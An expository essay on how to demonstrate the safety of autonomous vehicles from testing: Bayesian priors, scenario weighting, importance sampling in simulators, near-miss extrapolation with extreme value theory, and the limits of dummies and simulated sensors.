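The main objection to all these calculations is that they leave out what is known about a car before the test. Its engineers had reasons for choosing the design, and they have already tried it in simulation and on a closed course. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor begins with a *prior distribution*, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and uses the test results to revise those probabilities.

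A prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but no assessor has grounds for all of those probabilities, so many pick a convenient curve. This choice hardly matters when the data include plenty of failures, but when they include none, it can largely determine the result.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports instead of choosing a curve. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In the paper, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but has no opinion about how the remaining 10% is spread over the worse failure rates.

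The least favourable prior is that of a sceptic who accepts the 90% but otherwise makes the assumptions under which clean miles are least informative. The sceptic assumes that a good car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, because an even safer car would be more likely to have a clean record. A bad car is assumed to be only just worse than human drivers, because such a car would have a clean record fairly often. The death rate per mile is then either *g* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a good car or *h* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ for a bad one.

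The odds start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1, in favour of the good car. To be 95% confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. After *n* clean miles, they have multiplied them by

[(1 − *g*) / (1 − *h*)]ⁿ,

which is very nearly e raised to the power *n*(*h* − *g*). Setting this equal to 2.11 gives *n* = 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

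The same calculation can also lengthen the test. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence that the car is good needs 476 million miles. An assessor with about 50% needs the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's, and one with 95% needs no road test. The distances aren't quite comparable, because Kalra and Paddock's 95% is the chance that a bad car would have been caught, while the 95% here is the probability, given the prior, that the car is good.

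A single death during testing greatly increases the distance the conservative method requires. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the sceptic's most damaging assumption is that a good car would be as safe as that limit allows. A death would then be almost impossible for a good car, so it points strongly to a bad one. By their formula, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical calculation goes from 275 million to about 435 million. In their example with 43 deaths, the classical method needs 5 billion miles to support a rate 20% below the human one, and the conservative method needs 79 billion. Prior confidence therefore shortens the test only while there are no deaths. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the assumed limit,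 which no one can measure directly.

### Where the confidence could come from

The 90% matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for it. One is the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Littlewood and Strigini had already worked out how little confidence such a record gives. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But here a success means a car that really was 100 times safer than human drivers. Nobody has eight such cars, and the zero-failure formula requires about 27 billion miles without a failure to demonstrate that level of safety for just one. The rule also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there was no accepted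 way to measure resemblance for software.

The car's design is a more promising source of prior confidence. Many autonomous cars have a separate safety system that monitors the main driving software and can stop the car. This system can be built without machine learning and kept simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. Suppose the driving software makes a potentially fatal mistake once in a million miles, and the safety system misses one such mistake in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the car would kill someone once in 10 billion miles, which is close to the 100-fold improvement. Testers could check the driving software with about 3 million failure-free miles and the safety system with about 30,000 failure-free emergency stops. They can run that many tests in simulators and on closed courses, so testing without people could in principle supply much of that confidence.

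As with the van's stop system, the protection is much weaker if the driving software and the safety system can fail for the same reason, such as low sun that blinds the cameras of both. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one program is often hard for the others. To measure how often both systems fail together, testers would again have to wait for a very rare event.

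Littlewood and Strigini thought combining a good development record with a long test without failures would justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. That seems right for cars too. A well-argued safety system can justify some prior confidence, and the stages without people are the natural place to establish it. The figure of 90% for a 100-fold improvement is an illustration, and Zhao and colleagues do not show that it is justified for any actual car.

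### Repeated trials and changing machines

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Suppose the van's 300 clean trials were ten crossings, each run 30 times in a simulator with identical settings. The repeats would add nothing, because the software does the same thing each time. The testers would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26% rather than 1%. Real driving varies more, but a week of it in one quiet suburb still has some of the same weakness.

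Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor only suspects that successes come in clusters, trials without a failure raise confidence at first but start to lower it if the run continues long enough. For example, a good machine that fails once in 100,000 trials has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million trials without a failure. Such a clean record would be surprising even for that machine, but not if the tests were too easy or the test oracle was missing failures. After such a long run, a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the tests can reveal failures.

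Confidence in a machine that might be perfect levels off rather than falling in this way. If an assessor gives a 70% chance that the machine has no faults and a 10% chance that successes cluster, confidence can't rise above 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however long the machine runs without a failure. To become more confident, the assessor needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the tests catch faults planted on purpose.

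The calculations also assume a constant failure rate, although developers change the software throughout testing and move cars between cities. Butler and Finelli noted that a rate that varies over time makes the testing problem harder. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a car needs after a software change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough for 95% confidence, and its developers then install a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the new version needs no further road testing. It needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

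The last figure is larger than the 69 million needed to test a car from scratch because that test began with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than people. The assessor of the new version has no direct confidence of that kind and knows only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city. A modest doubt about a software change can therefore require more testing than all the testing done before it. This favours making small changes whose effects engineers can trace, and running long tests only once the software has stopped changing.

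### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

A test record without failures is only as informative as its log, and logs often lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm by stopping a safe manoeuvre, or miss a danger by allowing an unsafe one. Many logs record that the monitor was wrong but not which of these errors it made. Salako and Muhammad examine how much this omission matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference.

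Until a failure occurs, the assessor needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log records which of two kinds of error the monitor makes. After one failure, the number can differ much more. In one example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor errs no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions and one error. If the log omits the kind of error, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more clean decisions to get back to 95% confidence. If the log gives the kind, and the assessor assumes a small minimum rate for each kind, about 10 trillion are needed. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* makes one of the two kinds of error, no amount of clean operation is enough.

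The more detailed log leads to a more pessimistic conclusion because a missed danger is much stronger evidence of a bad monitor than an unspecified error. For example, a good monitor might err once in a million decisions, almost always with a false alarm, and miss a danger only once in a trillion. A bad monitor might err once in 1,000 decisions, half the time by missing a danger. If the log records only "one error", the bad monitor is 1,000 times more likely than the good one to make such an error. If the log records "one missed danger", the bad monitor is 500 million times more likely to make it. The decisions without errors count equally in both cases.

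When a log records only the number of errors and not their types, conservative Bayesian inference can give a more optimistic result than an assessment that used the full facts. Using the least favourable prior doesn't prevent this, because it gives the worst conclusion consistent with the bare count, which doesn't reflect the possibility that all the errors were of the rarer and more damning kind. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible division of the errors. With two unlabelled errors, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, and reports the lowest of the three.

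Salako and Muhammad's decision counts come from invented scenarios and do not convert errors by a monitor into deaths per mile. The infinite result is also a worst case that depends on a rather extreme suspicion about good monitors. Testers should still record the kind of each failure, though this is difficult on the road. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether there would have been a collision otherwise, and the calculations do not allow for mistakes in that judgement. On a closed course the testers place the dummy themselves, so they usually know whether the van needed to brake.

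## Can tests be designed to reveal rare failures sooner?

Almost every mile of ordinary driving is easy. The grocery van could drive for years without meeting a child who runs out from behind a bus, and none of those miles would show whether it stops for one. Testers can learn more from each test by staging dangerous situations, making them more common in a simulator, or counting near misses as well as collisions. These methods all require fewer miles because they rely on assumptions about traffic or the machine, and a dangerous machine can look safe if an assumption is wrong.

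### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

In *scenario-based testing*, engineers divide the operational design domain into kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and test each one deliberately. Predefined scenarios don't occur in their natural proportions, as *TeraSim* (2025), a description of a traffic simulator, points out, so testers weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario arises:

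*θ* = *s*₁*θ*₁ + *s*₂*θ*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*θ*ₙ.

Here *θ* is the overall failure rate, *s*₁ is the share of real encounters in the first scenario, and *θ*₁ is the machine's failure rate in that scenario. The calculation for the van in wide streets and narrow lanes was a two-term sum of this kind.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a bus once in 100,000 encounters with other road users. Testers stage this 3,000 times with a dummy, and the van always stops. By the rule of three, it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 such cases, at 95% confidence. The scenario therefore adds at most

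1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

to the overall failure rate, or 1 failure in 100 million encounters. To reach the same bound by random testing, the van would need 300 million clean encounters, of which only about 3,000 would involve the child. The random encounters would have one advantage, because they would also put a bound on failures in every other situation.

The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often the scenario occurs. If children run out ten times as often as the testers believe, the bound on the scenario's contribution is ten times too low. The 3,000 tests also have to vary as real cases do, with children of different heights and speeds, in different light.

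A scenario missing from the list does more damage. Suppose tests show that the listed scenarios together cause at most 1 failure in 10 million encounters. But the list omits a person lying in the road, which happens once in a million encounters, and the van fails to stop in half of these cases. This scenario alone causes 1 failure in 2 million encounters, five times the bound for all the listed scenarios combined. Further tests of the listed scenarios would never reveal it.

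A tester could add a term for "everything else", but the failure rate in those situations is unknown and might be as high as 100%. If the list covers 99.99% of encounters, the overall bound is then no better than 1 in 10,000. To keep the bound near 1 in 10 million, the tester has to show that unlisted situations are about that rare, which would take some 30 million recorded encounters, all of them on the list. The recordings can come from cars with human drivers, so collecting them exposes nobody to the new machine.

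A list of test scenarios can leave out many crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Michigan of Autoware, an open-source driving program, in 14 simulated scenarios. The scenarios represented crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, so more than a third of crashes were of types with no scenario. Autoware passed six of the 14. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but had a collision in 79% of the 33 cases without a crosswalk. A list whose only pedestrian scenario was at a crosswalk would have missed this failure.

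Liu and colleagues also let Autoware drive whole laps in simulated traffic. It sometimes got stuck at a small roundabout after another vehicle edged in, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers then fixed this fault, which the researchers think would have been hard to expose with a list of scenarios.

Testers can instead choose cases from recordings of real driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with about 56,000 fifteen-second recordings, including 90 crashes, from a large American study of everyday driving. Their algorithm picked 118 cases that covered common and unusual situations, then weighted them to resemble the full set. Testers can use the weighted results to compare an automated system's crash risk with that of human drivers.

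This makes the list depend less on what engineers can imagine, but it can still have gaps. Qian and colleagues left out crashes that involved no other vehicle, partly because the radar recordings did not describe the surroundings well enough. They also reasoned that such crashes mostly come from human errors such as distraction, which automated systems reduce. But an autonomous car might leave the road for other reasons, such as faded lane markings, and testing it on these 118 cases would do little to reveal that risk.

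### When to stop, and which faults the tests find

Testers often measure progress by *coverage*, the share of listed situations they have tried. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing that full coverage does not measure the residual risk, meaning how often the machine will still fail in use. Coverage does not account for how often each situation occurs or how likely the machine is to fail in a slightly different version of it.

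Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose five quantities describe a cut-in, including the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. If testers divide each quantity into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations. With 20 bands, there are 3.2 million. Testers could report 100% coverage in either case without knowing whether the van is safe enough, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, but applying it would still require an estimate of that risk.

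One might still expect chosen scenarios to be the better way of finding faults, but Zhao and colleagues show that this is not always so. In their simplest model, a machine has one fault, which makes it fail in a share *r* of the situations it meets in real use. If testers find the fault, they remove it completely. After *t* random tests, the chance that they have missed it is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate is

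*r*(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

If each chosen test instead has a chance *d* of revealing the fault, the expected failure rate is *r*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. Chosen tests do better only if *d* is larger than *r*.

For example, if a fault causes a failure once in 10,000 real situations, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. If the testers' scenarios are ten times as likely to trigger the fault, that chance falls to about 0.005%. If they are only one-tenth as likely to trigger it, because the testers expected trouble in the wrong places, the chance rises to about 90%.

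The same thing can happen when testers divide their effort evenly. With 100 scenarios, each gets 1% of the tests. If the fault lies in a scenario that makes up 0.01% of real driving, that scenario gets 100 times as many tests as it would from random driving. But if the scenario makes up 20% of driving, it gets only one-twentieth as many. The second case is a realistic worry, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

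Chosen scenarios may also reveal mainly faults that are hardly worth removing, like those in Adams's IBM study that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Ordinary driving is most likely to find the faults people meet most often, but neither method is always better. The one-fault model also leaves out repairs that introduce new faults.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

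Testers who want both speed and an estimate of the failure rate can use *importance sampling*. They alter the simulator so that dangerous events happen much more often than in real traffic, then correct for the change by giving each crash a smaller weight. The estimated crash probability is

(1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

*N* is the number of simulated trips, and *x*ᵢ describes what the surrounding traffic did on trip *i*. *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the trip ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight is the probability *p* of that traffic in real life divided by its probability *q* in the altered simulator.

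Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 10,000, and the testers make a cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 500 cut-ins and ten crashes, the estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 crashes per million trips. At the real rate of cut-ins, the testers would need to simulate about 5 million trips to see ten crashes.

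It is hard to choose which test conditions to make more common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the ideal choice would give the failure probability with no random error, but constructing it requires already knowing that probability. In practice, algorithms approximate the ideal choice from the failures they have found so far.

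In the best-known demonstration on cars, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments and otherwise drive as people do (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare that the neural network had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore trained only on the moments when a crash was near, which in one comparison meant discarding 99.3% of the data.

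In the basic experiment, each test was 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. The altered traffic caused a crash in about 3 tests out of 1,000, about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic did. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% required 190 million tests with natural traffic and about 91,000 with altered traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, altered traffic reduced the number of tests required from 1.7 million to about 1,800.

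Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two closed tracks while it reacted to virtual traffic, so a collision could not hurt anyone. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. They had first trained the virtual cars on digital copies of the tracks, so the small number of track tests depended on earlier simulation. The method varied road layouts and the movement of other vehicles, but not weather, roadworks or other conditions that can cause crashes.

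For the estimate to be correct on average, every crash that could happen in real traffic must also be possible in the altered simulator. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that even then, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise if testers concentrate on one way of failing and overlook another.

Suppose the van crashes if a gust pushes it more than four standard deviations to the right or more than three to the left. The testers know only about the danger on the right, so they centre the simulated gusts four standard deviations to that side. About half the runs end in a crash, and the weighted estimate settles at about 3 crashes per 100,000 gusts. The true figure is about 138, more than 40 times as high. This simulator would produce a crash on the left only about once in 800 billion runs. Until it does, the results agree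 closely with one another, and the testers can't tell from them that the estimate is wrong.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. Their program learns a region of conditions meant to contain every failure, along with some harmless cases, and estimates the probability of the whole region. The guarantee relies on the assumption that, roughly, making a harmful condition more extreme never makes it safe. A driving program could violate this, for instance by braking for a very close car but not for one slightly farther away.

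Feng and colleagues underestimated the crash rate when the virtual cars learned from tests generated by the cars' own changing behaviour. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed way of driving that kept exploring other possibilities.

The Michigan work of 2026 builds on these methods. Liu and colleagues made the simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle and adjusted how often this happened. These simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. The researchers tested Autoware in this traffic, making dangerous moments more frequent and weighting the results to correct for that. Autoware had about 3 crashes per *thousand* miles, 1,000 times the human rate.

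Ordinary simulation would also have quickly revealed a crash in a car that crashes about every 330 miles. Acceleration matters most for cars close to the human level, and this result doesn't show how well the method would work for them. Liu and colleagues decide which moves to make more common by estimating how likely each one is to cause a crash for a human driver. A machine may fail in situations that people find easy, and the simulator would make few of those more common. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect those vehicles.

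In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested more capable software, the driving system of a commercial autonomous truck. When a nearby vehicle cut in, they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. One search algorithm, trained to find harmful errors, then produced collisions in about 95% of 300 runs. Another produced them in only 3%, but its collisions were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur. The computing cost was between two and 52 cents per collision.

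The algorithms were looking for collisions, so neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, and Warner and colleagues did not convert their results into an overall rate. The errors they started from were also meant as a limit on what an acceptable sensor might do, not as a measurement of a real one. The experiment is a very efficient kind of debug testing, so a gate that depends on the truck's failure rate needs other evidence.

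Some developers already use a related technique called *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose one simulated trip in ten brings the van within 10 metres of another vehicle, one in ten variations of those trips brings it within 5 metres, and so on, with a collision at the sixth step. The probability of a collision is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, but no step requires simulating an event rarer than one in ten. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that the technique becomes difficult when a scenario has many variables. Like importance sampling, it can also miss one kind of collision if its steps lead towards another.

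Importance sampling also works for AI language models. The weights are easier to calculate than in traffic because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports estimates for more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the settings the researchers could check best, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The method covers only the randomness in the model's own actions, so it does not estimate how often users will put the model in a dangerous situation.

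### From near misses to crashes

Testers can also count a *surrogate measure*, a more frequent event that stands in for a rare serious one. Near misses and hard braking are common choices. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, which analyses the same American driving study that Qian and colleagues used, defines a near crash as a situation where someone had to make a rapid, unplanned manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The study recorded 2,272 near crashes and 1,465 crashes. Most of the crashes must have been minor, since even one tyre leaving the road counted. Near crashes under this definition were only about one and a half times as common as crashes of all kinds, though far more common than deaths.

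The number of near crashes depends on how researchers define them. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several definitions that give different counts from the same recordings. One relies on how sharply the car slows and swerves, while another also counts following the vehicle ahead by less than 0.6 seconds. Counts of hard braking also depend on the definition used. According to *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1*, researchers use such events partly because they assume that these rise and fall with crashes.

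The older way to estimate a crash rate from a count of near misses was to assume the same risk everywhere, for example one crash for every 1,000 near misses. In *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa instead proposed using *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

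For traffic, researchers often start with *time to collision*, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. A collision has a time of zero. Suppose the van comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision in one encounter in 1,000, within 1 second in one in 10,000, and within half a second in one in 100,000. Each half-second reduction is ten times rarer, so if the pattern continues, a collision happens once in a million encounters.

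Real data rarely follow such a neat pattern, so researchers fit a curve. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives the chance of a collision as

*ζ* × (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *u* is the threshold for a near miss (1.5 seconds in the example), and *ζ* is the share of encounters below it (one in 1,000). The scale *σ* describes how quickly closer calls become rarer, and the shape *ξ* describes whether that decline slows or speeds up. The steady tenfold steps in the example correspond to a shape of zero and a scale of about 0.22 seconds. Researchers can fit such curves to every event beyond a threshold, as here, or to the closest call in each period. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on 4,189 lane changes.

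The estimated collision rate can be very sensitive to the shape parameter *ξ*. If *ξ* is 0.1 instead of zero, the van has about 5 collisions per million encounters. If *ξ* is −0.1, the van has about 8 per billion, over 600 times fewer. Yet the two curves differ by less than a factor of two in how often the van comes within 1 second of a collision, so a tester with only a few dozen near misses could not reliably tell them apart.

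Some checks against real crashes are encouraging. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* compares extreme-value estimates with five years of crash records at each study site. The estimates fell within the records' margin of error, but that test is fairly easy to pass when crashes are few. With five recorded crashes, for instance, any estimate from about 1.6 to 11.7 would fall within the 95% margin. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers later applied the method to data from autonomous vehicles' own sensors to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

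### What near misses can say about deaths

Getting from near misses to deaths takes two conversions:

deaths per mile = near misses per mile × crashes per near miss × deaths per crash.

A fall in near misses shows a proportional fall in deaths only if the number of crashes per near miss and the number of deaths per crash stay the same. Suppose the van has 100 near misses per million miles, with one crash for every 100 near misses and one death for every 200 crashes. It would kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles. A new version of the software halves the near misses but reacts later in those that remain, so there is now one crash for every 25. The new version would kill one person per 100 million miles, twice the previous rate.

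Predicting crashes from near misses requires an estimate of how many crashes occur per near miss, and for a new machine the only data may be about human drivers or an earlier version. People and machines fail in different ways. If near misses are counted by hard braking, a cautious van that brakes for plastic bags may add many that would never have become crashes. A van that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake at all, so the count would miss the most dangerous failure. Uber's decision to switch off its car's emergency braking would probably have lowered such a count and made the car look safer. Time to collision, measured from outside the vehicle, is a better choice because it registers a close pass whether or not the van reacts.

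Extreme value theory can estimate crash rates from near misses only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, with the same causes. If near misses mostly come from late braking in queues, while deaths happen when the cameras fail to detect pedestrians at night, a curve fitted to the near misses can't predict the deaths. Testers would have to separate out the near misses caused by detection failures and collect enough of them, and these may be almost as rare as the deaths.

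The number of deaths per crash also varies widely with speed and with who gets hit. A hundred scrapes in a car park may carry less risk of death than one near miss with a cyclist on a fast road. On a closed course, testers can let the van hit a dummy and record the speed at impact. They can combine those speeds with injury data from past crashes to estimate how many of the van's collisions would kill.

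## Do results obtained without people hold where people are present?

The speed at which the van hits a dummy predicts an injury only if the van would have responded the same way to a person. Lin and colleagues' argument depends on results from tests without people also holding when people are present.

Tests without people can give the wrong failure rate for a given situation, because a dummy does not look, move or react to the machine as a person would. They can also contain the wrong mix of situations. Finally, the machine may respond to signs that it is in a test.

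### Dummies and simulated sensors

Many new cars brake automatically for pedestrians, and researchers have tested them extensively with dummies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS researchers varied the clothes and the street lighting and drove three models towards an adult dummy at 25 miles an hour. The Honda CR-V, rated "advanced" at night, hit the dummy in 84% of runs, while the Subaru Forester, rated "superior", hit it only once. Neither the Honda nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Of the two rated cars, the one with the higher rating did better, but the Honda's rating did not indicate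 that reflective strips would keep it from braking.

The American Automobile Association repeated its 2019 night tests on newer cars. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the cars avoided a dummy in standard clothing in 60% of runs, up from 0% in 2019. When the dummy wore the high-visibility clothing of road workers, the night results varied by car, from better avoidance to complete failure to detect the dummy. By day, the clothing did not worsen the results.

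These experiments compare one dummy with another, because driving a car at a volunteer to test whether it stops would be dangerous. Sensor readings from dummies are easier to compare with those from people. *Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests* found that a dummy could stand in for a person on radar at distances of 5 to 15 metres, but that its readings differed more from a person's at longer distances. The van needs about 28 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, so at that speed it has to detect a pedestrian at a distance where the dummy is a less reliable substitute.

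Simulated tests use artificial sensor readings as well as artificial people. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with tests on a closed track. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, turned right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car came unsafely close to the pedestrian in about 2% of 1,294 simulated versions. The researchers then staged seven versions on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. Versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in five of eight track runs, including one collision. Versions that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs.

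Even with this level of agreement, most of the dangerous cases could be ones that the simulator passed. Of the 1,294 versions, about 26 were unsafe in simulation and the other 1,268 were safe. If the same proportions held for all of them, about 16 of the 26 would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because it relies on a single bad run and the researchers chose several of the safe versions for being close to the limit. Still, when danger is rare, even a small share of wrong "safe" results can outnumber the correct warnings.

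Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car to look for the cause of such differences. One driving system detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering. The researchers ran both systems in a simulator and in the real room. They also tried two mixed setups. In the first, the real car moved while its software received simulated images. In the second, they inserted virtual obstacles into the car's real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

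| System and course | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

One system performed better in the simulator than in the real room, and the other performed worse. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the first system the exact positions of the obstacles instead of sensor readings, it completed every run in both settings, so its failures came from obstacle detection. A simulated test that supplies exact positions, as Liu and colleagues' test of Autoware did, cannot reveal detection failures.

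Inserting virtual obstacles into real images worked best, and testers could use the same method to add virtual pedestrians to the images from a full-sized van on an empty course. But the samples are small, and the obstacles in these experiments stood still.

Testers also cannot correct a simulator's results with a single factor. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier study with a model car, found that corrupted camera images caused more failures, and worse ones, in the physical car than in its simulated copy, but images that the researchers altered to fool the software caused more failures in the simulator.

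### Measuring a simulator's fidelity

In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called *risk estimation fidelity*. Testers estimate the failure rate once from simulated scenarios (*θ*ˢ) and once from real ones (*θ*ʳ). The simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|*θ*ˢ − *θ*ʳ| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*,

which means that the estimates differ by less than a tolerance *ε* with a confidence above 1 − *α*.

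In their invented example, near misses count as failures, and the simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its failure rate is within 2 percentage points of the rate on the road. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88, so the probability is only about 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises it to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%).

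The difference between the estimates comes from chance variation in the simulation, chance variation on the road, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. If testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, as in the example, they learn the simulator's failure rate very precisely, but the 500 real scenarios and the remaining bias still limit how well they know the failure rate on the road.

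Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is weak for rare failures. If the car has no collisions in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two estimates agree perfectly, but by the rule of three, based on the road sample alone, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.6%. They also point out that similar rates can come from different failures. On the hard course, for example, the two model-car systems together failed in 5 of 13 simulated runs and 4 of 13 real ones. Although these totals are similar, the camera system had all the simulated failures and the other system had all the real ones. Testers therefore need to compare failures case by case as well as in total.

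### People who react

Unlike a pedestrian, who watches the vehicle and decides when to go, a dummy follows its track whatever the vehicle does. In one of Fremont and colleagues' unsafe runs, Apollo drove on because it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian dummy would walk around the car. A person might have done so, or stepped back, or frozen. The run therefore shows that Apollo's prediction was wrong, but not how the encounter would have ended with a person.

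Simulated pedestrians can react if someone writes rules for them. In the driving simulator *AETHER* (2026), a pedestrian's decision to cross depends on the gap in traffic, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crosswalk and whether the approaching vehicle gives way. The developers fitted most of the rule to recordings of real pedestrians, but the recordings contained too few cases of vehicles giving way, so they assumed the size of that effect. The assumption matters for a cautious driverless van, which may give way much more often than human drivers do.

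*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes two other weaknesses. Models built from theories of human behaviour mostly cover a simple decision to cross a single lane or wait, while models trained on recordings have too few dangerous cases to learn from. The paper's own simulated pedestrians, which learn by trial and error, reproduce known human behaviour such as hesitating and speeding up to get out of the way, even with several lanes and heavy traffic. This does not show whether people would behave the same way around an unfamiliar machine.

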